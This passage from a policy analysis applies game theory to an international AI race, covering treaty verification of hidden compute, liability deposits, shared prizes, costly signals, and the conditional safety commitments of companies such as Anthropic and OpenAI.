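AGI fits this picture badly because, in RAND's model, its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a repeated version in which each round passes without AGI with probability p. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Until then they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. In each round without AGI, a country gets C if both restrain, D if both race and F if it races alone. (D is a return here, not a disaster.)

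If each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)/p × (k − c) < C − F

In a prisoner's dilemma, k is larger than c, so restraint has to bring a higher payoff than racing alone in the rounds before AGI arrives. With the numbers from the running example, C has to exceed F by about 0.67 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and by 6 if it is 50%. This condition looks hard to meet, because a country that races alone would normally also have better products before AGI arrives.

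The condition is easier to meet if the countries can respond to each other. With a grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p)k + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country that cheats loses once both countries race, which is the shared harm plus the difference in ordinary returns. The right side is what it gains in the round when it races alone. If AGI is very unlikely in any one round, p is close to 1 and ordinary returns outweigh everything else, so restraint holds as long as C is larger than D.

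The effect of the prize is easiest to see if ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries do. The condition then reduces to p > (k − c)/k, and the threshold is again 0.375 because the chance that the race continues now acts as the discount factor. If AGI arrives in the round in which A cheats, A gets 66 on average and B cannot retaliate. If it doesn't arrive, both race and A expects 50. With a 50% chance of AGI in that round, cheating is worth 58, so A holds back. With a 70% chance, cheating is worth 61.2, so A cheats.

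If discovery takes four rounds, the agreement holds only if the chance that AGI arrives before B finds out is below 62.5%. An agreement can therefore fail as AGI gets closer, even if inspections, penalties and preferences stay the same. The real limit is probably stricter, because RAND's model keeps p fixed. In the model, racing changes who is likely to get AGI first but not how soon it arrives, whereas a secret crash programme would presumably bring it closer.

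### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, with an international agency to enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival, published a much more detailed draft in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and some research into better algorithms, possibly for decades.

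Table 10. What the main provisions of MIRI's draft do

| Provision | Function |
|---|---|
| Parties report training runs above 10²² operations in advance, with all code and data | Monitoring |
| American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve such a run | Monitoring |
| Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s has to be in a monitored facility | Monitoring |
| Authorities track new chips, look for existing ones, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers | Monitoring |
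| Members impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project | Penalty |
| Only members may own or operate large groups of AI chips, under supervision | Changed payoffs: raises R |
| Members stop research that would make training more efficient | Changed payoffs: lowers T |

The research ban changes the payoffs because a party with a hidden data centre gains less from cheating if it has to use old algorithms. The ban also protects the monitoring, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year.

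The penalties would work best against third countries, which depend on the two leading powers for chips and trade. If one of the leading powers cheated, the other would have to impose the penalty. Article III requires the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to decide by consensus, and the council's tasks include approving challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations). As worded, this seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely partly on their own intelligence services and to enforce the agreement in parallel.

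Scher and colleagues also discuss how little time the other countries might have to respond if one openly left the agreement. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, the one that left might build a superintelligence quickly. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. In repeated-game terms, the others would have many more rounds in which to punish a cheat before it could build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of existing AI.

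### What inspectors could see

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with several possible agreements, under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) concludes that states cannot confidently verify rules on large-scale AI until researchers make significant progress on a list of technical problems.

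Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals, including these two, and asked at what size of facility each method stops working. They think inspectors could control the chips they know about. Cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations would show what the chips were doing, and in the worst case inspectors could shut a facility down. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only three companies make the memory they need.

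Existing chips in undeclared facilities are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

For each facility, the next table shows what they say is visible and how long it would need to reach the lowest and highest ceilings in four draft agreements. The times assume that each chip runs at half the H100's peak speed.

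Table 11. Hidden facilities of different sizes

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
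| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 640 years |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is hiding the facility, and they can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

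Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, a hidden facility of 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited run over a weekend. One such run would not win the race, since DeepSeek-R1 and other 2025 models already exceed that ceiling. A cheating party would have to keep training for much longer, which gives the other side more chances to detect it. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷, the same facility would need six years to complete one prohibited run, but the agreement would permit far more capable models.

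If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites will probably miss a project that small. Checking a ban on research is a different task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for it, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring known organisations or the use of declared chips.

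Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which facilities observers could find. They do not estimate how long the search would take or say what should happen after a discovery, and an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma depends on both.

### When monitoring is itself a threat

More intrusive inspections catch more violations, but they can also make a deal less attractive. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model one state that could arm in secret and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. But inspectors may also learn where the first state is weak and what would be worth attacking. The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if some level of access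 meets both requirements.

Suppose a side gains 6 by breaking the compute cap and the penalty for cheating is 20. The probability of detection then has to be above 30% to deter cheating. Satellites and spies provide only 20%, while full inspections provide 60%, which makes the expected penalty 12. But if each side's inspectors also learn secrets that raise the gain from cheating to 14, the cap fails even with inspections.

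According to Coe and Vaynman, a deal would always be possible without this trade-off, however great the temptation to cheat. A state that could see its rival's every move would learn of cheating at once and could respond as well as if there had been no deal, so signing would leave it no worse off.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements were limited to weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. They estimate that these arms races account for almost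 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off mattered in some very large failures of arms control, but they don't show that it caused every failure in them.

The trade-off is worse when the thing to be limited is small or looks like a civilian product, and when other secrets lie close to it. Large data centres, like warships, are easy to count from outside. But outsiders can't see what the chips are computing, and inspectors who go in to check will be close to the developer's most valuable code and data. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take away storage devices or data, but they could still remember useful ideas they saw there.

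Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could let states and companies prove compliance without revealing their secrets. If so, the tools could raise the probability of detection without making the agreement more dangerous to either side. Baker's list of unsolved problems suggests that such tools aren't ready for a treaty that depends on them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can also lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

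An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and equally vulnerable. It warns that rivals who think AI could give one of them a lasting monopoly may have no such reason to hold back.

### Liability and shared prizes

If AGI ends the game, a penalty imposed afterwards may come too late. Tan therefore proposes that a developer place a large sum with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond before deploying AGI. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

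Both sides bear the loss from a disaster, but only the side that deploys loses the deposit, so the deposit doesn't cancel out when the leader compares going first with following. In the earlier example (V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 200), the leader expected −60 and the follower −100. If the leader also loses a deposit of 80 when its AI turns out to be misaligned, it expects −100 too, and no longer gains by going first.

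Tan's more ambitious target is that nobody deploys AGI until its value is high enough to benefit the two sides combined. The deposit then has to be 2D, because each side loses D in a disaster and the leader would otherwise ignore the other side's loss. In the example, a deposit of 400 raises the AGI value at which a side deploys from 20 to 420.

Tan's formula doesn't quite match his proposal. In the formula, a developer loses its deposit only if its AI is misaligned, but under the proposal it loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. If an uncertified developer is certain to lose the deposit, the deposit can be half as large in this example, so 40 is enough to remove the advantage of going first and 200 is enough to meet the more ambitious target.

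Tan accepts that liability triggered by an existential disaster would be useless, because nobody could collect damages afterwards. The developer would therefore have to pay a deposit beforehand and lose it for deploying without a certificate. He adds that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so a deposit that discourages unsafe deployment reduces both survivable and existential disasters.

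This answers the objection about timing but leaves practical problems. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, though he argues that smaller sums would still help. He also concedes that a side expecting total dominance might willingly forfeit the money. It is also hard to think of a custodian that a government developer could not pressure.

Another option is to share the prize, which reduces the gain from winning. If the winner in RAND's model must give 10 of its 100 to the runner-up, the competitive gain k falls from 16 to 12 and the temptation T − R falls from 6 to 2. The expected penalty then has to exceed only 2, and the discount factor needed in the simple repeated game falls from 0.375 to about 0.17. If the winner must give 20, k falls to 8 and the race becomes an assurance game, so mutual restraint can last without any penalty.

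Tan's model requires more sharing because each side takes it for granted that the other will deploy. In his example, the follower has to receive 40% of the prize before leading loses its advantage. To meet his more ambitious target, the follower's share has to be

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is about 48% here. The share rises towards one half as the possible disaster gets worse. At exactly one half, neither side gains by being first, however valuable the AI is.

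Tan suggests a windfall clause, under which the parties agree in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI. The winner would have to keep this promise after it had won, when the others might no longer be able to make it pay. MIRI's draft offers members access to supervised chips, which avoids this problem because members benefit while the agreement lasts, and if one cheats, the others can withdraw its access before anyone has won.

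## Assurance games: conditional promises, signals and verification

A compute cap needs penalties or a shared prize when each side would rather break it than keep it. If racing alone would hurt a side more than it helped, the obstacle is doubt about whether the other side will restrain itself. The running example becomes this second kind of game if the shared harm c rises from 10 to 25 while the competitive gain k stays at 16. Each side then gets 60 if both restrain (R), 51 if it races alone (T), 35 if both race (P) and 19 if it restrains alone (S).

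Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the premises of people who want the United States to race, but argue that these premises imply that racing is self-defeating.

### From the case for racing to an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman find two premises behind the case for racing:

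- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it finished. It would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
- States are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean for them, and care above all about their own survival.

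They then argue that, given these premises, a race risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

The argument about war is that a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The racing state would be safe if its rival didn't grasp the stakes, but the argument assumes that states are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work at such a scale. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A state that races alone is the obvious target, which is a strong reason to think that R exceeds T. How strong depends on whether the rival would risk nuclear retaliation, and Katzke and Futerman claim only that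 it might.

They take no position on the probability of losing control. They argue that the military premise makes the danger worse, since a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control, and a sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control it. This shows that c is larger than it would be without the premise, but not that it is larger than k.

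The premise that states care only about survival fills that gap. Such a state gains nothing by dominating a rival that holds back, so racing alone brings it danger and no benefit. In Papenhausen's model, the value of winning would then be zero, and any chance of doom would make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman therefore say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint.

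But much of the case for racing rests on wanting to win. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to shape the world that follows, which gives victory a value beyond survival. Even a state that wanted only to survive might value a victory that ended the rivalry for good, since either side can leave a treaty later. The argument also depends more than it seems to on states being well informed. A government can believe that superintelligence would win wars without being convinced that anyone could lose control of it, and so see a large k and a small c.

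The third danger is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. This gives American voters a reason to fear racing, but it gives the few people who would be in control a weaker one, and an authoritarian government might welcome the extra power.

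The argument therefore makes an assurance game plausible for states driven mainly by fear, both of the technology and of each other. But such states might still build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. With these numbers, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

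### Required confidence

Suppose A believes that B will restrain with probability q. A then expects qR + (1 − q)S from restraining and qT + (1 − q)P from racing. Restraining is worthwhile if

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

The left side is what A gains by restraining if B restrains, and the right side is what A loses if B races, each weighted by its probability. Solving for q gives the required confidence:

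q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a payoff table that contains an error. As printed, it gives 2 to a side that restrains alone and 0 to a side that races alone. Since both get 1 if both race, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would be harmony. But they write that a side should race if the other does, so they evidently meant the two numbers the other way round. With them swapped, R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and the required confidence is 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%.

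That low figure depends on the low payoff from racing alone (T = 2). If T were 9, the game would still be an assurance game, but the required confidence would be 50%.

In RAND's model, R − T equals c − k and P − S equals k, so the formula reduces to q* = k/c.

Table 12. Required confidence in the running example (k = 16)

| Shared harm | T | R | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
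| c = 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 80% |
| c = 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | 64% |
| c = 32 | 44 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 50% |
| c = 100 | −24 | 60 | −40 | −56 | 16% |

If a second racer adds further harm d, the required confidence is (k − d)/(c − d). With c = 25 and d = 10, it falls from 64% to 40%, because the added harm reduces the gain from joining a race that the other side has started.

Katzke and Futerman write that the required confidence falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. This is true in the table, where the gap (R − P) equals c, but not in general. If P and S both fell by 50, mutual racing would be far worse, yet the required confidence would stay the same, because a side that expected its rival to race would still lose just as much by holding back.

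### Why both may race when both prefer restraint

Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) distinguishes two ways one equilibrium can be better than another. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more. In a symmetrical game with two choices, it is risk dominant if a player who thinks the other equally likely to make either choice would do better by playing their part in it. Mutual restraint is payoff dominant in every assurance game, but it is risk dominant only if the required confidence is below one half, which in the running example means c must exceed 32. At c = 25, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side that thinks its rival equally likely to race or show restraint should race.

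Harsanyi and Selten at first held that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi later changed his mind and made risk dominance the criterion.

Small disagreements about the danger can make matters worse. Suppose each side makes its own estimate of c, and the estimates differ slightly. A side whose estimate is below 16 races whatever it expects of its rival. A side whose estimate is just above 16 would hold back if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 16, so this side races as well. A side with a slightly higher estimate must then allow for a rival that races for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to higher estimates up to 32, where an even chance that the rival will hold back is enough. Two sides that both put the harm near 25 would therefore race, each fearing that the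 other will race out of the same fear. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) worked out the general form of this argument in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

This is a reason for rivals to assess the danger jointly and in public. If they study it separately and in secret, each side has to guess what the other found, even when their answers are nearly the same. With a joint study, each side knows what the other has read.

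### How good verification has to be

In an assurance game, monitoring doesn't have to lead to a penalty. It only has to give each side enough confidence in the other.

Suppose monitors have a probability m of catching a lone racer early enough for the other side to start racing too. A racer who is caught gets P instead of T, and the side that was restraining gets P instead of S. In the running example, the required confidence becomes (1 − m)k/c. With c = 25, monitors that catch half of all violations in time reduce the required confidence from 64% to 32%, and restraint becomes risk dominant. The calculation includes no penalty for cheating, because the other side responds only by racing, which it would do anyway to protect itself.

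False alarms are more of a problem than missed violations. If each side's monitors wrongly report a violation one time in ten, at least one side will receive a false report in 19% of cases. That side will then race against a rival that was keeping the cap, and the rival will race in reply. Monitors who miss some violations may be good enough for this game, but they need a way to check an alarm before anyone acts on it.

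Katzke and Futerman also conclude that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification, and that states would hardly need to enforce it because the prospect of war might be enough. They expect a ban on superintelligence to be fairly easy to verify. They draw on Vaynman and Volpe's finding that arms control suits technologies whose military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones and which a state hasn't built into the rest of its economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nothing would yet depend on the result.

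They concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. The hidden facilities that Koopmanschap and Barten describe show how small a forbidden project might become. It is also less clear than in 2024 that such a project would be distinct from civilian AI, because companies now speed up their own AI research with general-purpose models like those they sell.

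### When words are enough

If two rivals both prefer mutual restraint, promising it might seem enough, because a side that expects the other to show restraint has no reason to break its own promise.

Aumann (1990) found a flaw in this reasoning. *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* describes a game that, in the terms used here, gives both players 9 if both restrain and 7 if both race. A player who races alone gets 8, and one who restrains alone gets 0. The required confidence is 7/8, so a cautious player may well intend to race. But that player still wants the other to restrain, because racing alone gives it 8 instead of 7. It would therefore promise restraint as readily as an honest player would, so the listener learns nothing from the promise.

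Aumann's objection applies whenever T exceeds P. In many textbook versions of the stag hunt, a hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets the same hare whatever the others do, so he has no reason to lie about that plan. In RAND's model of an AI race, however, T − P equals k, so a side that intends to race always gains if its rival holds back.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, took the objection seriously but still expected talk to help. Whether it does depends largely on when the speaker decides what to do. A player that has already decided to race will say whatever is useful, but one that is still undecided and expects the other to believe its promise does best by keeping it.

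Laboratory experiments support both sides to some extent. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let pairs of participants choose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing to someone who chose it alone. The risky option therefore had the higher expected score only if a participant was more than 80% confident that the other would choose it too. In the later rounds, almost no pairs reached the better equilibrium without communicating. When one participant could announce a plan beforehand, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did.

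The safe option paid the same whatever the other person did, so these participants had no reason to mislead each other. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested a game in which players did have a reason to mislead. Messages still helped when senders sent them before choosing, but much less when senders had already chosen, which fits the reply to Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that talk was less effective when each player had a stake in what the other chose, as Aumann had predicted.

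The participants in these experiments played for small sums and could see each other's payoffs, so they had to guess only what the other person would do. Governments and AI companies also have to guess what their rivals stand to gain. A rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences would make the same promise as everyone else and then break it, so the laboratory results probably overstate how much promises can help in an AI race.

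### Signals that cost something

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) addresses this doubt about preferences, in which a state doesn't know whether its rival would return restraint or exploit it. A state that would return restraint can show this with a costly signal, which must be worth sending for a state that wants mutual restraint but not for one that wants to exploit its rival. Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet government that hoped to overrun western Europe would have been unlikely to give up those troops.

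The running example can show how large a signal has to be, using illustrative numbers that are not Kydd's. Suppose A is either careful and expects a shared harm of c = 25, or bold and expects c = 10. B is careful and will restrain only if A first does something that lowers A's own payoff by s. A careful A would then restrain too, but a bold A would race.

Table 13. When it pays A to send a signal that costs s

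| A's type | Payoff with the signal | Payoff without it | A sends it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (c = 25) | 60 − s | 35 | s is below 25 |
| Bold (c = 10) | 66 − s | 50 | s is below 16 |

The signal separates the two types if sending it takes between 16 and 25 off A's payoff. If it takes off 20, a careful A still ends up with 40, compared with 35 without signalling. A bold A would get 46 by signalling and 50 without it, so it doesn't send the signal. In this model the lower limit is k and the upper limit is the harm that a careful side expects from racing.

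The table assumes that A knows B is careful. If A is only 90% sure, the range shrinks to between 14.4 and 20.9. At the required confidence of 64%, the range disappears, so a side that distrusts its rival has no reason to go first.

Signalling helps if both sides can do it before either has to choose. A careful side then restrains itself only if it sees the other's signal, and otherwise loses no more than the payoff it gave up to send its own. If each side puts the chance that the other is careful at r, sending the signal has to reduce the sender's payoff by between 16r and 25r, which is possible however low r is. At r = 10%, a reduction of 2 is enough, because a bold side has little to gain by faking a signal when its rival is probably bold too. Rivals who distrust each other could therefore start by exchanging small concessions at the same time.

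Some recent steps by AI companies might be signals of this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial". Whether the delay reassures anyone depends on whether a less careful company would have done the same. A company would also delay a model that wasn't ready, or one that seemed too dangerous to the company itself to release.

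OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 raise the same question. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's own models, and evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Even a company that cared only about its own liability might have stopped for those reasons.

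Giving outsiders access to a company may be a more informative signal than a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees. A company that plans to cut corners risks more by granting such access, since the evaluators might find out, whereas a six-week delay may be about the same burden for careful and careless companies.

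Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract recruits and other companies copy them to compete. If he is right, better recruiting offsets some of the expense of safety work, which makes such work more common. But a practice that helps with hiring is also a weaker signal, because a company with no interest in restraint would adopt it too.

### Promises that depend on the other side

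Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side could commit to restraint if the other side also restrains itself. This promise is easy to keep in an assurance game, because the side making it would want to match the other's restraint anyway, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would want to break the promise as soon as the other side showed restraint. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise between states could change their preferences when survival is at stake, so a conditional promise can be only as reliable as the preferences behind it.

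Two conditional promises may also achieve nothing. If A and B each promise to stop if the other does, they keep their promises whether both stop or both race.

An agreement that takes effect only once enough parties have joined avoids this problem. If A and B both sign, both show restraint and A gets R. If B doesn't sign, the agreement never starts and A gets P, the same as if it hadn't signed. A never has to show restraint alone, so it doesn't need confidence in B before signing. But any party whose signature is necessary can block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because some of them haven't ratified it.

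The rule protects the parties only until the agreement starts. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would sign, and each would then gain by cheating. A signature therefore shows that a party would rather have a cap that everyone keeps than an open race, but not that it would keep the cap itself.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's safety policy began with an unconditional promise. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

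The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument implies that S is worse than P, which is true in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. The policy then makes three promises that depend on competitors.

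Table 14. Anthropic's commitments tied to competitors

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
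| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A player in an assurance game would make Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. Its other promise applies when it leads, and restraint then carries little risk because no competitor is close enough to exploit it. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor whose safeguards Anthropic can't assess. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

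The promise to match also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds. If there were four competitors and Anthropic were 90% sure of each independently, it would be only 66% sure of all four. That would be just enough in the two-player example at c = 25 and far more than enough at c = 100, but it would hardly count as strong evidence. A company that thought the danger was very great should be willing to act on weaker evidence.

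These conditions may soon matter. The policy defines a highly capable model by a threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, judging by the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated a day earlier, the company says its newest released model probably hasn't met it. If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, the promises that involve delay depend mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

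OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied it and linked to the 2025 announcement.

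Both clauses follow the logic of an assurance game, but they differ in what happens when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's clause, the requirements stay in place until there is evidence that a rival has released something unsafe. Under Anthropic's promise to match, the stricter standard applies only once there is evidence that rivals are careful. Two companies with clauses like OpenAI's would therefore keep their safeguards while neither knew what the other was doing, but two with clauses like Anthropic's might each wait for the other. But under OpenAI's clause, a rival can gain from unsafe work until others notice. The clause also refers only to releases, so it doesn't cover dangerous systems that a rival uses in-house.

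It is unclear how much a rival should rely on either clause. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and the company need not publish the new version before the day it takes effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy now contains only statements of intent, and regrets the loss of earlier commitments that Anthropic had treated as damaging to break. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive.

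In an assurance game, an unconditional promise that rivals believe removes all their doubt and gives a careful rival every reason to hold back. But it leaves the company that made it exposed if a rival isn't careful. Changing to a conditional promise removes that exposure, but also some of the reassurance. Anthropic may also find it harder to convince rivals that it will keep its next promise, because it dropped one as competition grew.

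Anthropic has described a stronger temptation to defect than these clauses allow for. In June 2026, Quartz reported, the company said that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other's compliance. It also said "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued could take the lead. If that incentive outweighs the added danger, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint slowdown would need penalties as well as verification.

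## Chicken: threats, sabotage and who gives way

An AI race is a game of chicken if a lone racer adds less shared harm than it gains by racing (c < k), but a second racer adds more than it gains (d > k). With k = 16, c = 10 and d = 20, the payoffs T, R, S and P are 66, 60, 34 and 30.

Table 15. Chicken with k = 16, c = 10 and d = 20

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 34, 66 (equilibrium) |
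| A races | 66, 34 (equilibrium) | 30, 30 |

These numbers fit a race in which a lone developer has time to test its systems but two close rivals don't. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) links the size of the possible disaster to the speed of development, and d would be large if a second racer made the first one hurry. But an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both consider certain defeat worse than a high risk of ruin. If so, P is higher than S for both governments, and neither would give way just because the other was racing.

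### Guessing what the other side will do

When the two sides are equal, the payoffs don't determine which of them should give way. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random. If B restrains with probability q, A's expected payoff is 60q + 34(1 − q) from restraining and 66q + 30(1 − q) from racing. These are equal when q is 0.4, so in this equilibrium each side restrains with a probability of 40%. Both restrain 16% of the time, exactly one races 48% of the time, and both race 36% of the time. Each side's expected payoff is 44.4.

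Governments don't choose at random, so these probabilities are better read as each side's uncertainty about the other. A does better to race if it is more than 40% sure that B will hold back. In chicken, proof that B is careful therefore encourages A to race, whereas in an assurance game A holds back once it is sure enough that B will too.

In general, the probability of restraint is (d − k)/(d − c). If d doubles to 40, this probability rises to 80% and both sides race 4% of the time. Each side's expected payoff is then 54.8, so on average both are better off when mutual racing is more dangerous.

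### Committing to race

If A convinces B that A will race whatever happens, B does better to hold back and get 34 than to race and get 30, and A then gets 66. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins at chicken for the same reason. B doesn't have to be certain, because it does better to give way once it thinks A is more than 60% likely to race. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the winner is whoever seems readier to risk a crash, whether through bluster, swagger or reputation. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a risk that neither side fully controls so that the other side backs down.

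An announcement alone is weak evidence that A will race, because A, like B, would rather back down than race against a determined rival. To make B give way, A needs a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as a law that keeps a project funded whatever rivals do, and B has to learn of it before making a commitment of its own.

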